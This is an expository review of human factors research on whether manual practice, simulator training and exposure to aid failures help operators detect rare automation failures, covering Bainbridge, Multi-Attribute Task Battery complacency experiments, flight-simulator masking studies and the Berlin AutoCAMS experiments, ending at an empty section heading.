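# Whether simulator training and manual practice restore operators' detection of rare failures after automation

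## Why people miss the rare failures of automated systems

Automation usually moves people from doing a task to supervising the machine that does it. Airline pilots watch an autopilot, control room operators watch a plant that regulates itself, radiologists read scans alongside software that reads them too, and programmers review the work of AI agents. The machine is nearly always right, and the person is there to catch its rare failures. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have known for over forty years that people do this poorly and overlook faults they can recognise. The usual remedy is practice, through simulator sessions, spells of manual work, or faults that a trainer plants. Whether practice restores detection depends a good deal on why people lost it.

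*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem and deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them, but leave them the tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. These include watching for abnormal states and taking control when they occur. This is the hardest part of the old job, and automation has removed the daily work through which operators learned to do it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills operators had gained by running them by hand, experience their successors would not have. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most spending on training.

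### Noticing, diagnosing and taking over

Suppose a controller keeps the liquid in a tank at a set level by opening and closing an inlet valve. A small leak starts. The controller opens the valve a little further, the level stays where it should be, and no alarm sounds. An operator who notices that the valve is open wider than usual has detected that something is wrong. Diagnosis is working out that the cause is a leak rather than a drifting gauge or heavier demand downstream. Takeover is then operating the valve by hand to bring the level down safely. Bainbridge described how automatic control camouflages a disturbance by counteracting it so well that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

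The three steps draw on different abilities. For takeover, Bainbridge pointed to studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators used very few actions and the output moved smoothly to its new value, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. Manual skill, especially timing, decays without use, so someone who ran the plant well years ago may handle it like a novice today. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the plant's response, because an odd reading could come from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

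To diagnose a failure, operators need to know how the process behaves and what the plant is currently doing. People can easily retrieve their knowledge of the process only if they use it often. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a supervisor called in by an alarm has not had that time.

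Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. There is no obvious reason why an afternoon of manual practice should change that. Alarms can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Bainbridge also did not trust the traditional remedy of making operators keep a log, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

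The tank example illustrates several terms that recur in this research. An automation failure is any occasion when the automated system does the wrong thing or fails to act or warn. The silent alarm is an automation miss, meaning that something is wrong and the system gives no alert. If the operator fails to notice the leak because no alarm reported it, that is an omission error. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation, as when a diagnostic aid reports a faulty gauge and the operator recalibrates it while the tank goes on leaking. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. The first failure is the one an operator meets after a stretch of faultless operation.

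*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* describes a comparison of people handling the same events with and without an automated aid. In that comparison, omission errors came from having the aid rather than from a general tendency to complacency. The aid also modestly improved people's performance on the events where it worked.

Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a fault from a normal state, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person demands before reporting a fault. Of two operators with the same sensitivity, one may call the supervisor at the first odd reading and raise many false alarms, while the other waits for overwhelming evidence and misses some real leaks. If people report more faults after training, they may have become better at detecting faults or only more willing to report them. Researchers have to count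 false alarms as well to tell which, as studies of airport X-ray screening routinely do.

### Experiments with an imperfect engine monitor

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from experiments using the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, software that NASA's Langley Research Center issued in 1990. It puts several simplified cockpit jobs on one screen. In the tracking task, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window. In the fuel task, the participant keeps two main tanks at a fixed level by turning on and off pumps that draw from supply tanks, and a pump occasionally fails. The engine-monitoring task has four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers hover around the centre of the scale until a malfunction shifts one off centre.

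Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had an automatic routine monitor the engines while participants handled tracking and fuel management. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had described the design in detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults completed four half-hour sessions, each with three ten-minute blocks of sixteen malfunctions. When the routine detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the gauge corrected itself within four seconds. When the routine missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault cleared by itself. The experimenters told participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the malfunctions it missed, but also told them to focus on their other two tasks.

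The researchers kept the routine's reliability constant for one group and varied it for the other. In the first group, the routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block for half of the people and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. In the second group, its reliability alternated between those two values every ten minutes.

Both groups had detected malfunctions well when monitoring by hand, and they did not differ significantly in the first automated block. In each of the next eleven blocks, the group whose automation varied in reliability did significantly better than the group whose automation had constant reliability. After the fourth block, the variable group caught more than 80% of the malfunctions the automation missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. According to the journal article, the groups began to differ after about 20 minutes. Reaction times,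 tracking and fuel management did not differ between the groups, so the variable group's better detection did not come at the expense of speed or the other tasks. When the experimenters switched off the automatic routine for the last two blocks, the constant group improved but still did not reach the level of the variable group.

In a second experiment, the participants had nothing to do except watch the gauges. Singh, Singh and colleagues give the number of participants as sixteen in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*. Detection was very efficient, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. So the problem appeared only when the automated task competed with other work. This does not contradict Mackworth, because sixteen malfunctions in ten minutes is far more than the near-empty displays in vigilance research show.

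Singh and colleagues, reviewing the group's later work, report a follow-up in which pilots missed automation failures in much the same way as the university volunteers had. This partly answers the objection that the volunteers were not pilots. The reviewers also describe an experiment in which placing the gauges in a better position on the screen had no effect. It should have helped if people missed faults merely because the gauges were off to one side. The reviewers took this to mean that the problem is attention rather than where people look.

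These failures were frequent. At 87.5% reliability, the routine missed two malfunctions per block, or 12 an hour. At 56.25%, it missed seven per block, or 42 an hour. Participants in the more reliable condition had already encountered 20 misses by the time the routine shut down. No airline would accept a warning system that missed a fault every five minutes, and even at 99% reliability this task, with its 96 malfunctions an hour, would produce about one miss an hour. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also matter at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, which is plausible but an extrapolation. These participants knew from repeated experience that the automation failed. A person facing a first failure would not know this, and I see nothing in the results to suggest that person would do better.

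The detection scores alone don't fully establish the "complacency" in the article's title. Each fault disappeared after ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every twenty seconds would have missed about half of them, even if he recognised every fault he saw. Whether that is too seldom depends on how serious a miss is, and the instructions had told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks. The comparison between groups is better evidence of complacency. With the same instructions and other tasks, participants caught far more faults when the automation's reliability varied, and they did no worse on tracking or fuel, so the constant-reliability group could evidently have looked at the gauges more often without doing worse on those tasks.

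### When the automation does more of the work

Automated systems differ in how much of a job they take on. Some only highlight information, while others choose an action and carry it out. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) starts from a meta-analysis which found that as automation does more, workload falls and routine performance improves, but people know less about what is going on and do worse when they have to step in after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect should be greatest when a system goes from helping people analyse a situation to acting on it. However, Griffiths and colleagues note that some experiments have not found the effect and that the idea of such a boundary has critics.

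Their own experiment tested the trade-off in simulated air traffic control with 204 students, who had to stop pairs of aircraft from coming too close. For half of them, the automation highlighted every pair flying at the same altitude on converging paths, including harmless near-misses, and left the students to judge and act. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. The three half-hour scenarios contained thirty conflicts in total, and both kinds of automation missed the same six.

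Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. On this evidence, more automation delays the human response but may not make it less likely, which is a milder effect than the lumberjack analogy implies. Twelve seconds can still be too long in a cockpit or a car. The students with the weaker automation also raised more false alarms on near-misses, so some of their speed may reflect a greater willingness to report conflicts rather than better detection.

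Every three minutes the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation. When a student's workload was one point above their own average on the ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next conflict the automation missed. For fatigue, they were 1.40 times less likely. Higher trust than usual was associated with better performance, by a factor of 1.36, which fits poorly with the view that complacency is too much trust. An earlier experiment by the same group had found that rising trust slowed people down, but this one did not replicate that result. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may sometimes reflect a good sense of when the automation will err. For now, asking operators how much they trust a system seems a poor way to predict who will miss its failures.

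### Three explanations and the cures they imply

One explanation is lost skill. People who no longer do a task by hand forget how it feels when it goes right, so they fail to recognise when it goes wrong. If so, manual practice should help. This explanation is plausible over months and years, and close to common sense when operators have to take over control. But it cannot explain the engine-monitoring results, in which people who had just practised by hand and detected faults well fell behind within about 20 minutes.

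In another experiment in the 1992 report, twenty-four young adults alternated between ten-minute blocks of manual and automated work on the same battery of tasks. When a task returned to manual control, they did it about as well as people who had never had it automated. With six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of skill. Still, ten minutes of automation did no visible harm to manual skill, while twenty minutes were enough to impair monitoring. The students studied by Griffiths and colleagues first spent an hour judging 560 pairs of aircraft by eye, which the students in the earlier experiment had not done, and the two samples handled missed conflicts equally well. Because students were not randomly assigned to the extra hour, this comparison is only a hint, but it does not favour lost skill as the cause of missed detections.

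A second explanation is that people come to expect few failures because the machine is nearly always right, so they check it less often or demand more evidence before they intervene. The remedy would then be to let them experience failures. This explanation fits both the benefit of variable reliability and the partial recovery of the constant-reliability group after the automatic routine had shut down completely.

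The number of failures people encountered explains the results less well. In the constant-reliability group, participants who encountered seven automation misses per block did no better than those who encountered two. The variable-reliability group, which alternated between two and seven, averaged four and a half, the same as the constant group as a whole. If exposure alone kept people alert, the participants with the most misses should have been the best monitors. Parasuraman and his co-authors had predicted that consistency would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people fix their view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising it when the device keeps behaving the same way. On that reading, surprise helps people stay alert, and predictable failures would soon lose their effect. However, the subgroups probably had only six people each, so the lack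 of a difference between two and seven misses should be interpreted with some caution.

Bainbridge warned that planting faults to raise the failure rate would teach operators to distrust the system. She cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators kept making every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Planted faults have to make operators more vigilant without worsening their performance in this way.

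The remaining explanation is wandering attention. Operators have the skill and know that the system can fail, but they may be attending to a competing task or to nothing in particular, as happens to pilots on quiet stretches of a flight. The remedy is to keep them engaged by handing back some of the work or taking other work away. The strongest evidence for this explanation is the single-task experiment, in which detection recovered as soon as the competing tasks were removed. Workload and fatigue ratings from air traffic control also support it. But attention alone does not explain why variable reliability helped people whose other tasks were just as demanding. Expectation and attention probably work together, because a person who expects no failure has little reason to look up from a competing task such as managing the fuel tanks.

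The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention the central role. It reports that both beginners and experts become complacent, and concludes that simple practice cannot overcome this. It also concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the habit of relying on an aid's output instead of checking for oneself. How far these conclusions rule out training depends on what counts as simple practice. An hour of extra manual work, a session with an aid that gives wrong advice, and a surprise fault during a real shift could all be called training, and the three explanations give different reasons to think each might help.

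Operators can practise the task by hand before automation starts, during a manual block in the middle of a session, or on a schedule over months, as pilots do when they fly without the autopilot. All three make sense if operators miss failures because they have lost skill. A manual block should also help if the cause is inattention, because it brings the operator back into the task. Recurrent training, the repeated simulator sessions that licensed operators must pass, adds failures that are too rare or too dangerous to practise in live work. Trainers can also have people work with an automated aid that makes mistakes, so that they learn from experience that it can be wrong. Employers can also plant faults in live work, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

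Bainbridge herself proposed the first two kinds of remedy. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and wrote that where this suggestion is laughable, they need a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a faithful one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Still pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise some faults that show in steady readings. To learn to recognise a fault that appears as a change over time, like the slowly opening valve on the leaking tank, people need a simulator whose readings change.

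Her main doubt was whether training would transfer to situations that differ from those practised. Trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. She thought it ironic to drill operators in following instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the whole human factors profession, arguing that the profession uses training and procedures to suppress variation in how people work, although few of its remedies would succeed without that variation. An operator who has rehearsed known faults may handle them well and still fail to notice one that the training did not cover.

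## Manual control before and during automated monitoring: the laboratory experiments

Bainbridge thought that operators learn a process by running it by hand. If so, people who have controlled a system should be better at spotting its faults when they later only watch it. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested this with eighteen people and a moving target on a screen. Participants who steered the system noticed changes in its behaviour faster and more accurately than those who monitored it. This skill carried over when people switched from steering to monitoring, but people who switched from monitoring to steering gained nothing from their earlier practice.

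### What people learn by controlling

*The Internal Model*, an earlier conference paper by Kessel and Wickens on what appears to be the same experiment, describes the procedure. A target moved across a small screen along a partly predictable path. The participant used a joystick to keep a cursor on it while a random disturbance pushed the cursor around. In the automatic condition, the participant watched a simulated autopilot steer the cursor with a slight delay and a little random error.

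Occasionally the computer changed how the cursor responded to steering. The stick normally controlled a mixture of the cursor's speed and its acceleration, but after the change it controlled little except acceleration, so whoever was steering had to think further ahead to keep the cursor stable. The computer waited until the cursor was close to the target before making the change, so nothing jumped on the screen. Participants pressed a trigger when they noticed the change. If they had not pressed it after six seconds, the system gradually returned to normal.

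The experiment ran for six consecutive days with three groups, probably of six people each. The first group steered for three days and then monitored for three. The second did the reverse, and the third monitored throughout. Each three-day period began with a training day, on which participants saw the system behave normally and abnormally and practised telling the two apart. On each of the two test days, they completed fifteen trials of two and a half minutes, with about five changes per trial. The accuracy score accounted for false alarms.

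After three days of watching the system fail, with feedback after every trial, the third group monitored no better than newcomers. People who had spent those three days steering did significantly better than newcomers when they had no other task to do. General familiarity with the laboratory and the number of failures seen cannot explain this advantage, because the third group had as much of both. Steering had taught people something that watching had not, and they were still using it on the third day after they stopped steering.

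People who had monitored first had an advantage on their first day of manual testing, but it disappeared on the second.

Kessel and Wickens first thought that people who steer detect changes better because they feel them through the hand. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, reports that the same researchers later compared a joystick that resisted the hand with one that did not. People detected changes just as well without the resistance. Feel from the joystick also could not help someone who was only watching. According to the 1982 article, monitors with manual experience relied on different perceptual cues from monitors without it. They had probably learned by steering which features of the cursor's movement reveal a change, and kept looking for them.

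One comparison in the conference paper fits badly with this account. In a previous experiment, the same people both steered and monitored, and the advantage of steering was only about a fifth as large as when separate groups did each task. Monitoring performance was nearly identical in the two experiments, but people who only steered detected failures better than those who did both. Kessel and Wickens suggested that people who learn both tasks together rely on visual cues when they steer and neglect what they feel. But the participants in the previous experiment also had manual experience, so they should have monitored better than people who had never touched the joystick, and apparently they did not. Perhaps manual experience helps monitoring only if people get a sustained period of it first. This is a guess, because the groups were small and the comparison is across two experiments.

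The participants also had good reason to stay alert, because the system changed about twice a minute, always in the same way, and they earned more if they detected the changes. Under those conditions, manual experience made them better at recognising a subtle fault they were looking for. The result may not apply to operators who have stopped looking.

### More manual training before automation starts

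In the engine-monitoring task described earlier, operators can easily recognise a fault but can easily overlook it while doing the other two tasks. Manual training might therefore help less here than in the steering task, and the studies that Singh and colleagues review suggest that it does help less.

In a 2000 experiment, Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman gave people 30 or 60 minutes of practice doing all three tasks by hand before the automatic routine took over the gauges. The longer training did not reduce complacency, which was again worse under constant reliability. In 2005 Singh and a different set of co-authors again compared shorter with longer manual training. Participants with longer training caught more of the failures on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did report a lower workload. In two further experiments, the researchers lengthened people's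 training with the automation itself and gave them feedback on their performance, but neither improved detection.

All of these participants had some manual training, so the comparison doesn't show how people would have done with none. Half an hour may be enough to learn what an off-centre pointer looks like, in which case a second half-hour would add little. A group with no manual training might have done much worse than either of the others. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a modest benefit, especially when the averages lean towards longer training. But in the 2005 experiment detection still declined from session to session and from block to block, so even a full hour of recent manual practice was evidently not enough to keep people watching.

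An earlier experiment for the US Navy offers less direct evidence for the same conclusion. Over four half-hour sessions, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated ten-minute manual and automated blocks, as in the test of manual skill described earlier. Performance in the manual blocks improved steadily with practice, but performance in the automated blocks did not improve consistently. To make sure participants monitored the automated function, the researchers asked them at the end of some blocks how many small deviations it had shown, and participants reported about 40% of them. These deviations were not malfunctions, so the figure is not a failure-detection rate. The researchers concluded that people might need something other than simple practice to get the full benefit of this kind of automation.

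### Handing the task back in the middle

A block of manual control during automated monitoring comes after people have settled into monitoring, whereas prior training comes before they have had a chance to become complacent. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether such a block would restore people's detection of failures.

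Participants completed three 30-minute sessions, each divided into three ten-minute blocks. The automatic routine monitored the engines during the first four blocks, and all groups detected few of its failures. In the fifth block, one group monitored the engines themselves. In a second group, only participants whose detection had fallen below a set criterion did so. The control groups kept the automation throughout. The routine monitored the engines for everyone in the remaining four blocks, and both groups with a manual block caught significantly more automation failures than before.

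Singh and colleagues describe a 1993 conference version of the experiment in more detail. The routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions in every block. A tone and an on-screen message warned participants 30 seconds before they got the engine task back, and they were warned again before the routine resumed. The criterion in the second group was 55% detection over the first 40 minutes. Detection improved by 21.8% in the group where everyone had a manual block and by 21.4% in the group where having one depended on performance.

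Those figures are very probably percentage points rather than relative increases. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) put the improvement at approximately 66%. A rise of 21.8 percentage points would match that if detection started at about 33% and reached about 55%. That starting level is plausible, because Gawron cites a chapter by Parasuraman's group in which people detected less than 40% of engine malfunctions with automation and 70% by hand. Some doubt remains because O'Hara and Higgins describe the performance-based condition differently from the 1996 article's own abstract, and may have reported the percentage inaccurately too.

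On that reading, people went from catching a third of the automation's failures to catching a little over half, a substantial improvement but still well short of the 70% that people detected by hand. The improvement also rests on few events. If malfunctions came at the same rate as in the 1993 journal experiment, the routine missed two per block, so each participant encountered eight automation failures before the manual block and eight after it. A gain of 22 points would then mean that each person caught fewer than two additional failures. The after-effect was measurable over 40 minutes of automated work, and how much longer it would have lasted is unknown.

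If people averaged about 33%, most of them probably fell below the 55% criterion and got the task back, so the two groups would have received almost the same treatment. Their nearly equal gains therefore may not show that employers could save effort by giving manual blocks only to poor monitors.

Singh, Parasuraman, Deaton and Molloy repeated the experiment with American pilots and handed the engine task back to them more than once. Singh and colleagues report that the pilots detected failures about as well after the manual blocks as during them, and 29% better than before. This percentage is harder to interpret because it could be a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. Gawron reports that pilots detected less than 60% of failures with automation. From just under 60%, a relative gain of 29% would take them to about 77% and a gain of 29 points to almost 90%, and both are possible.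 The study also compared earlier and later phases for the same pilots, so they may have improved partly because they got used to the simulation. Still, the benefit lasted through a longer period of automated work than the benefit of the single block had, which makes repeated blocks more promising.

### A null result and how much it weighs

Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, did not find the benefit. Among their 60 participants, a block of manual monitoring made no significant difference to the share of automation failures detected. Their main aim was to compare the original Multi-Attribute Task Battery with its successor, MATB-II, on both older cathode-ray and newer liquid-crystal screens. Four groups each used a different combination of software and screen, and all four had the manual block halfway through. A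 fifth group used the original software on a cathode-ray screen and had no manual block. Mustapha Mouloua co-authored both this paper and the 1996 article, so an outsider's scepticism is unlikely to explain the result.

With sixty people divided among the groups, each group has only 12 to 15. By a rough calculation, a comparison of two groups this small would miss a true difference as large as the 22-point gain in the 1996 experiment roughly half the time. The calculation assumes that each person's score depends on eight failures, so chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. It also assumes that people differ in ability with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 22-point gain would then equal about 0.8 of the combined standard deviation.

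Pooling the four groups that had a manual block would improve the odds of detecting an effect. But those groups used different software and screens, and Stader and colleagues found that detection differed significantly between the two versions of the battery. The result should lower confidence in the manual block somewhat and makes a very large and dependable benefit less likely, but it is too weak to cancel the earlier finding. It also suggests that display details can matter at least as much as whether people get ten minutes of manual work.

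### Why a manual block might help

Even if the 1996 result is right, it is unclear how ten minutes of manual monitoring improved detection, because a manual block changes several things together. Participants practised recognising malfunctions, and they had many more to deal with. At sixteen malfunctions per block, the ten minutes gave them twice as many faults to catch as the automation had left for them in the previous 40 minutes. A tone and a message also directed them to gauges they had been neglecting, which they then had to monitor for ten minutes. Better detection afterwards could therefore come from fresher skill, a stronger expectation of faults, or a habit of looking that persisted for a while.

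Skill is the least likely of these explanations, as the 1993 experiment suggested. If people needed more practice at spotting off-centre pointers, a second half-hour of manual training should have helped more clearly than it did. The manual block differs from training beforehand in its timing, which should matter more for attention and expectation than for a simple skill that people already have.

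Manual control may help by making people expect malfunctions, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Someone who has just dealt with sixteen malfunctions knows that engines go wrong often and may check the automation more, despite learning nothing new about how many malfunctions it misses. In the steering experiment, seeing many failures without controlling the system did not help. This counts against the explanation, but those participants were already watching for failures and had little complacency to reduce.

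Researchers could separate the possibilities by adding three groups. The first would monitor by hand for ten minutes without any failures, which renews attention without showing people faults. The second would stay with the automation but encounter as many failures as the manual group, to test exposure alone. The third would hear the tone and see the message, then carry on as before. If the first group improved as much as the normal manual group, operators in a real plant could benefit from manual work even when nothing goes wrong. If only the second group improved, ordinary manual work would be of little use because faults are rare in a well-run plant, and trainers would have to introduce them deliberately.

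If attention is the main cause, variable-priority training is also a way to train it directly. People practise several tasks together while the instructor keeps changing which matters most, so that they learn to divide their attention deliberately. This suits the engine-monitoring problem better than more time on each task, because the participants could do every task but divided their attention poorly. Parasuraman's group took up the idea around 2000 and recorded eye movements as well as performance.

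### From the laboratory to a schedule

Adaptive automation changes how much it does for the operator in response to conditions such as high workload or poor performance. O'Hara and Higgins looked for evidence that it helps people detect automation failures and recover from them. They found only one specific test, the 1996 experiment, and described the support as quite limited. They also noted that many experiments on adaptive automation used greatly simplified simulations and inexperienced participants, and they wanted researchers to confirm the findings with professionals in real settings.

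A rule that returns work to people who monitor badly is also hard to apply outside the laboratory, because it requires measuring how well they monitor. That was possible in an experiment with twelve automation failures an hour, but a control room operator may go months without one and so have no detection score. Parasuraman and colleagues had noted in the Navy report that measuring performance may be impractical in highly automated systems, where operators do little that a computer can record. O'Hara and Higgins add that such a rule acts only after performance has declined. A fixed schedule avoids both problems. So does letting operators decide when to take the task back, which they generally prefer.

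O'Hara and Higgins warn that handing over a task can interrupt what the operator is doing and leave people unsure which tasks are theirs and which are the machine's. The laboratory participants had 30 seconds' notice, a single task to take back and no penalty for mistakes. In a real control room, an employer would have to weigh the mistakes operators make during the manual block against the additional failures they catch later.

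### Flying by hand while the failure develops

A simpler argument for manual work is that people may notice a fault sooner if they are in control when it occurs. This is separate from whether manual practice helps them monitor later, and the evidence on it is mixed. Gawron describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no outside visibility. The researchers varied whether the pilot or the autopilot controlled each axis. Pilots took longer to detect a failure on an axis they were flying by hand, and those were the only failures they missed.

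This is the opposite of the steering experiment's result. Gawron cites William Rouse's suggestion that controlling a system helps if the work provides clues to the failure and leaves the person enough capacity to use them, and otherwise just adds work. Following a target with a joystick meets both conditions, whereas landing blind may use up the attention a pilot needs to find faults. Wickens and Kessel's later research also suggests that the kind of competing work matters. Mental arithmetic impaired failure detection when people monitored the system, and a second steering task impaired it when they controlled it.

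Automation can also hide a failure by correcting for it, as the controller does in the leaking-tank example. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power on one engine over the Pacific. The crew noticed and tried to restart the engine, while the autopilot steered against the uneven thrust. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled onto its back and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. They had detected the engine failure but had not realised how close they were to losing control.

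Van den Eijkel (2023) tested this masking effect with twenty airline pilots for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*. The pilots flew a moving simulator set up as a small twin-propeller aircraft. In one scenario the left engine lost all power over a minute, and in the other, ice gradually made the nose pitch up and the elevator less effective. Each pilot met both problems twice, once when flying by hand and once with the autopilot holding heading and altitude. Van den Eijkel varied the order and mixed in four other flights, two without a failure. He told the pilots he was studying the simulator's realism, so that they would not spend the whole session looking for faults, and asked them to talk as if a co-pilot were beside them.

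| Problem | Who was flying | Average time to detection | Most common first clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 seconds | Engine pressure gauge (13 of 20 pilots) |
| Engine failure | Pilot | 20.8 seconds | Movement of the aircraft (13 of 20) |
| Icing | Autopilot | 77.7 seconds | Movement of the control column (12 of 20) |
| Icing | Pilot | 69.8 seconds | Nose tending to pitch up (20 of 20) |

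Flying by hand made no difference to how quickly pilots noticed the engine failure. They noticed icing about eight seconds sooner when flying by hand, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). The results probably differed because an engine failure gave pilots several clues. The autopilot could counteract the roll, but the pressure gauge still dropped and the aircraft still lost speed. The only real clue to icing was the need to keep pushing the nose down, and the autopilot did that for them.

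The averages understate the danger, because eight of the twenty pilots on autopilot noticed the icing only when the aircraft pitched up out of control, about 92 seconds after the problem began. By then the control column had moved all the way forward in front of them. Eleven of the thirteen pilots who had rested their hands on the controls noticed the problem before the aircraft pitched up, compared with one of the seven who had not. The median detection time was 69 seconds for pilots with their hands on the controls and 92 seconds for the others.

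The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who kept hold of the column may simply have been more attentive. But the explanation that they felt it move is straightforward, and it suggests that a pilot can get some of the benefit of manual flying with the autopilot on. Holding the controls can help only if the autopilot moves them when it steers, as it did in this simulator but does not on some aircraft. It did not help with the engine failure, when twelve of the twenty pilots had their hands on the column and none of the twenty mentioned its movement as a clue.

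The pilots did not always understand the problems they noticed. All of them correctly diagnosed the engine failure, but only six named icing as a plausible cause of the pitch problem. Others suspected a jammed elevator, a fault in the trim system or a shift in the aircraft's centre of gravity. Flying by hand had given every pilot a clear sign that something was wrong with the aircraft's pitch, but that sign was consistent with all of these causes.

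## Practising with an aid that fails: the Berlin process control experiments

Manual work does not show people how their automation goes wrong, but training with an aid that sometimes fails can. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tried this in several experiments published between 2006 and 2012. Their aid raised the alarm and named the fault, so it could fail by raising no alarm or by giving a wrong diagnosis. This let the researchers test whether experiencing one kind of failure protects people against the other.

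### The simulation and what the clicks measure

The experiments use AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep cabin conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within set limits until something breaks, for example when a valve leaks or a sensor gives false readings. The operator then has to find the cause and order the matching repair from a menu, since the wrong repair won't fix the fault. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. Meanwhile, the operator must also write down a reading every minute and click on a connection symbol whenever it appears.

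When an aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) detects a fault, it sets off a master alarm and shows the operator a diagnosis with a list of actions to take. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings, each of which is hidden until the operator clicks to reveal it for ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know what each person looked at and when.

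The Berlin experiments measured two kinds of checking. The first was how often people looked at readings while AFIRA reported nothing, which indicates how much they depended on it to raise the alarm. The second was how thoroughly they checked a diagnosis before ordering the repair. To score this, the researchers worked out in advance which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, then calculated the share of those readings each person opened.

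The diagnosis score avoids a weakness of the engine-monitoring experiments, which could not establish how often participants should have looked at the gauges. AutoCAMS also has no standard for how often participants should look during quiet periods, so clicks in those periods show only which group looked more often.

### Missed alarms in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a 2008 conference paper by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment with 24 engineering students. The researchers excluded one student for ignoring instructions. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On the second day, they trained with AFIRA for an hour, during which ten faults occurred, and then took the test.

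The researchers told all the students that AFIRA could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, it handled all ten training faults correctly. For the other half, it gave no alert for two of the ten, but every diagnosis it gave was correct. To make sure these students realised what AFIRA had missed, the experimenter had them record each fault and gave them feedback on their detection after every 20 minutes.

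The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the last and dealt correctly with the rest. The researchers counted an omission error if a student did not signal an unannounced fault before a reading passed the outer limit of its target range.

At the first miss, 80% of the students who had only received the warning made an omission error, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced misses in training. These percentages fit eight out of ten people and two out of eleven. At the second miss, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%, or two out of nine and two out of eleven.

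The difference at the first miss is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few people its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19 to 81 percentage points. The researchers also do not report false alarms, so the training may only have made people quicker to suspect a fault. An employer might accept that where false alarms have minor consequences.

The other students caught up after a single failure. They seem to have learned about as much from missing one fault in the test as the trained group had learned from two misses and an experimenter's feedback. So the training made a difference only at the first failure. Where failures are very rare, the first is the one that matters, because an operator may meet only one in a career and it may be a disaster.

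It is less clear why the training worked. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, students who had experienced misses opened an average of 19 readings a minute, while the others opened 14. This extra checking may explain why they caught more unannounced faults, but the difference only just reached statistical significance, and students who caught the first miss had not checked significantly more than those who overlooked it. The sample may have been too small to show the link. The record-keeping and feedback may also have given trained students useful practice at recognising a fault without an alarm.

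At the end of the test AFIRA gave its false diagnosis, and about 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. The errors were split almost equally between the two groups. Both groups had checked earlier diagnoses equally thoroughly, opening about 60% of the relevant readings. Before the false diagnosis, AFIRA had failed to raise the alarm four times for the trained students and twice for the others, yet most of them still accepted the diagnosis. This was reasonable from the trained students' point of view, because AFIRA had missed some faults but had never given them a wrong diagnosis.

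Students who spotted the false diagnosis had checked earlier diagnoses more carefully, opening 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. The two sets of students did not differ in how often they looked at readings during quiet periods. Watching for unannounced faults and checking an announced diagnosis therefore appear to be separate habits, and the training had changed only the first.

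### False diagnoses in training

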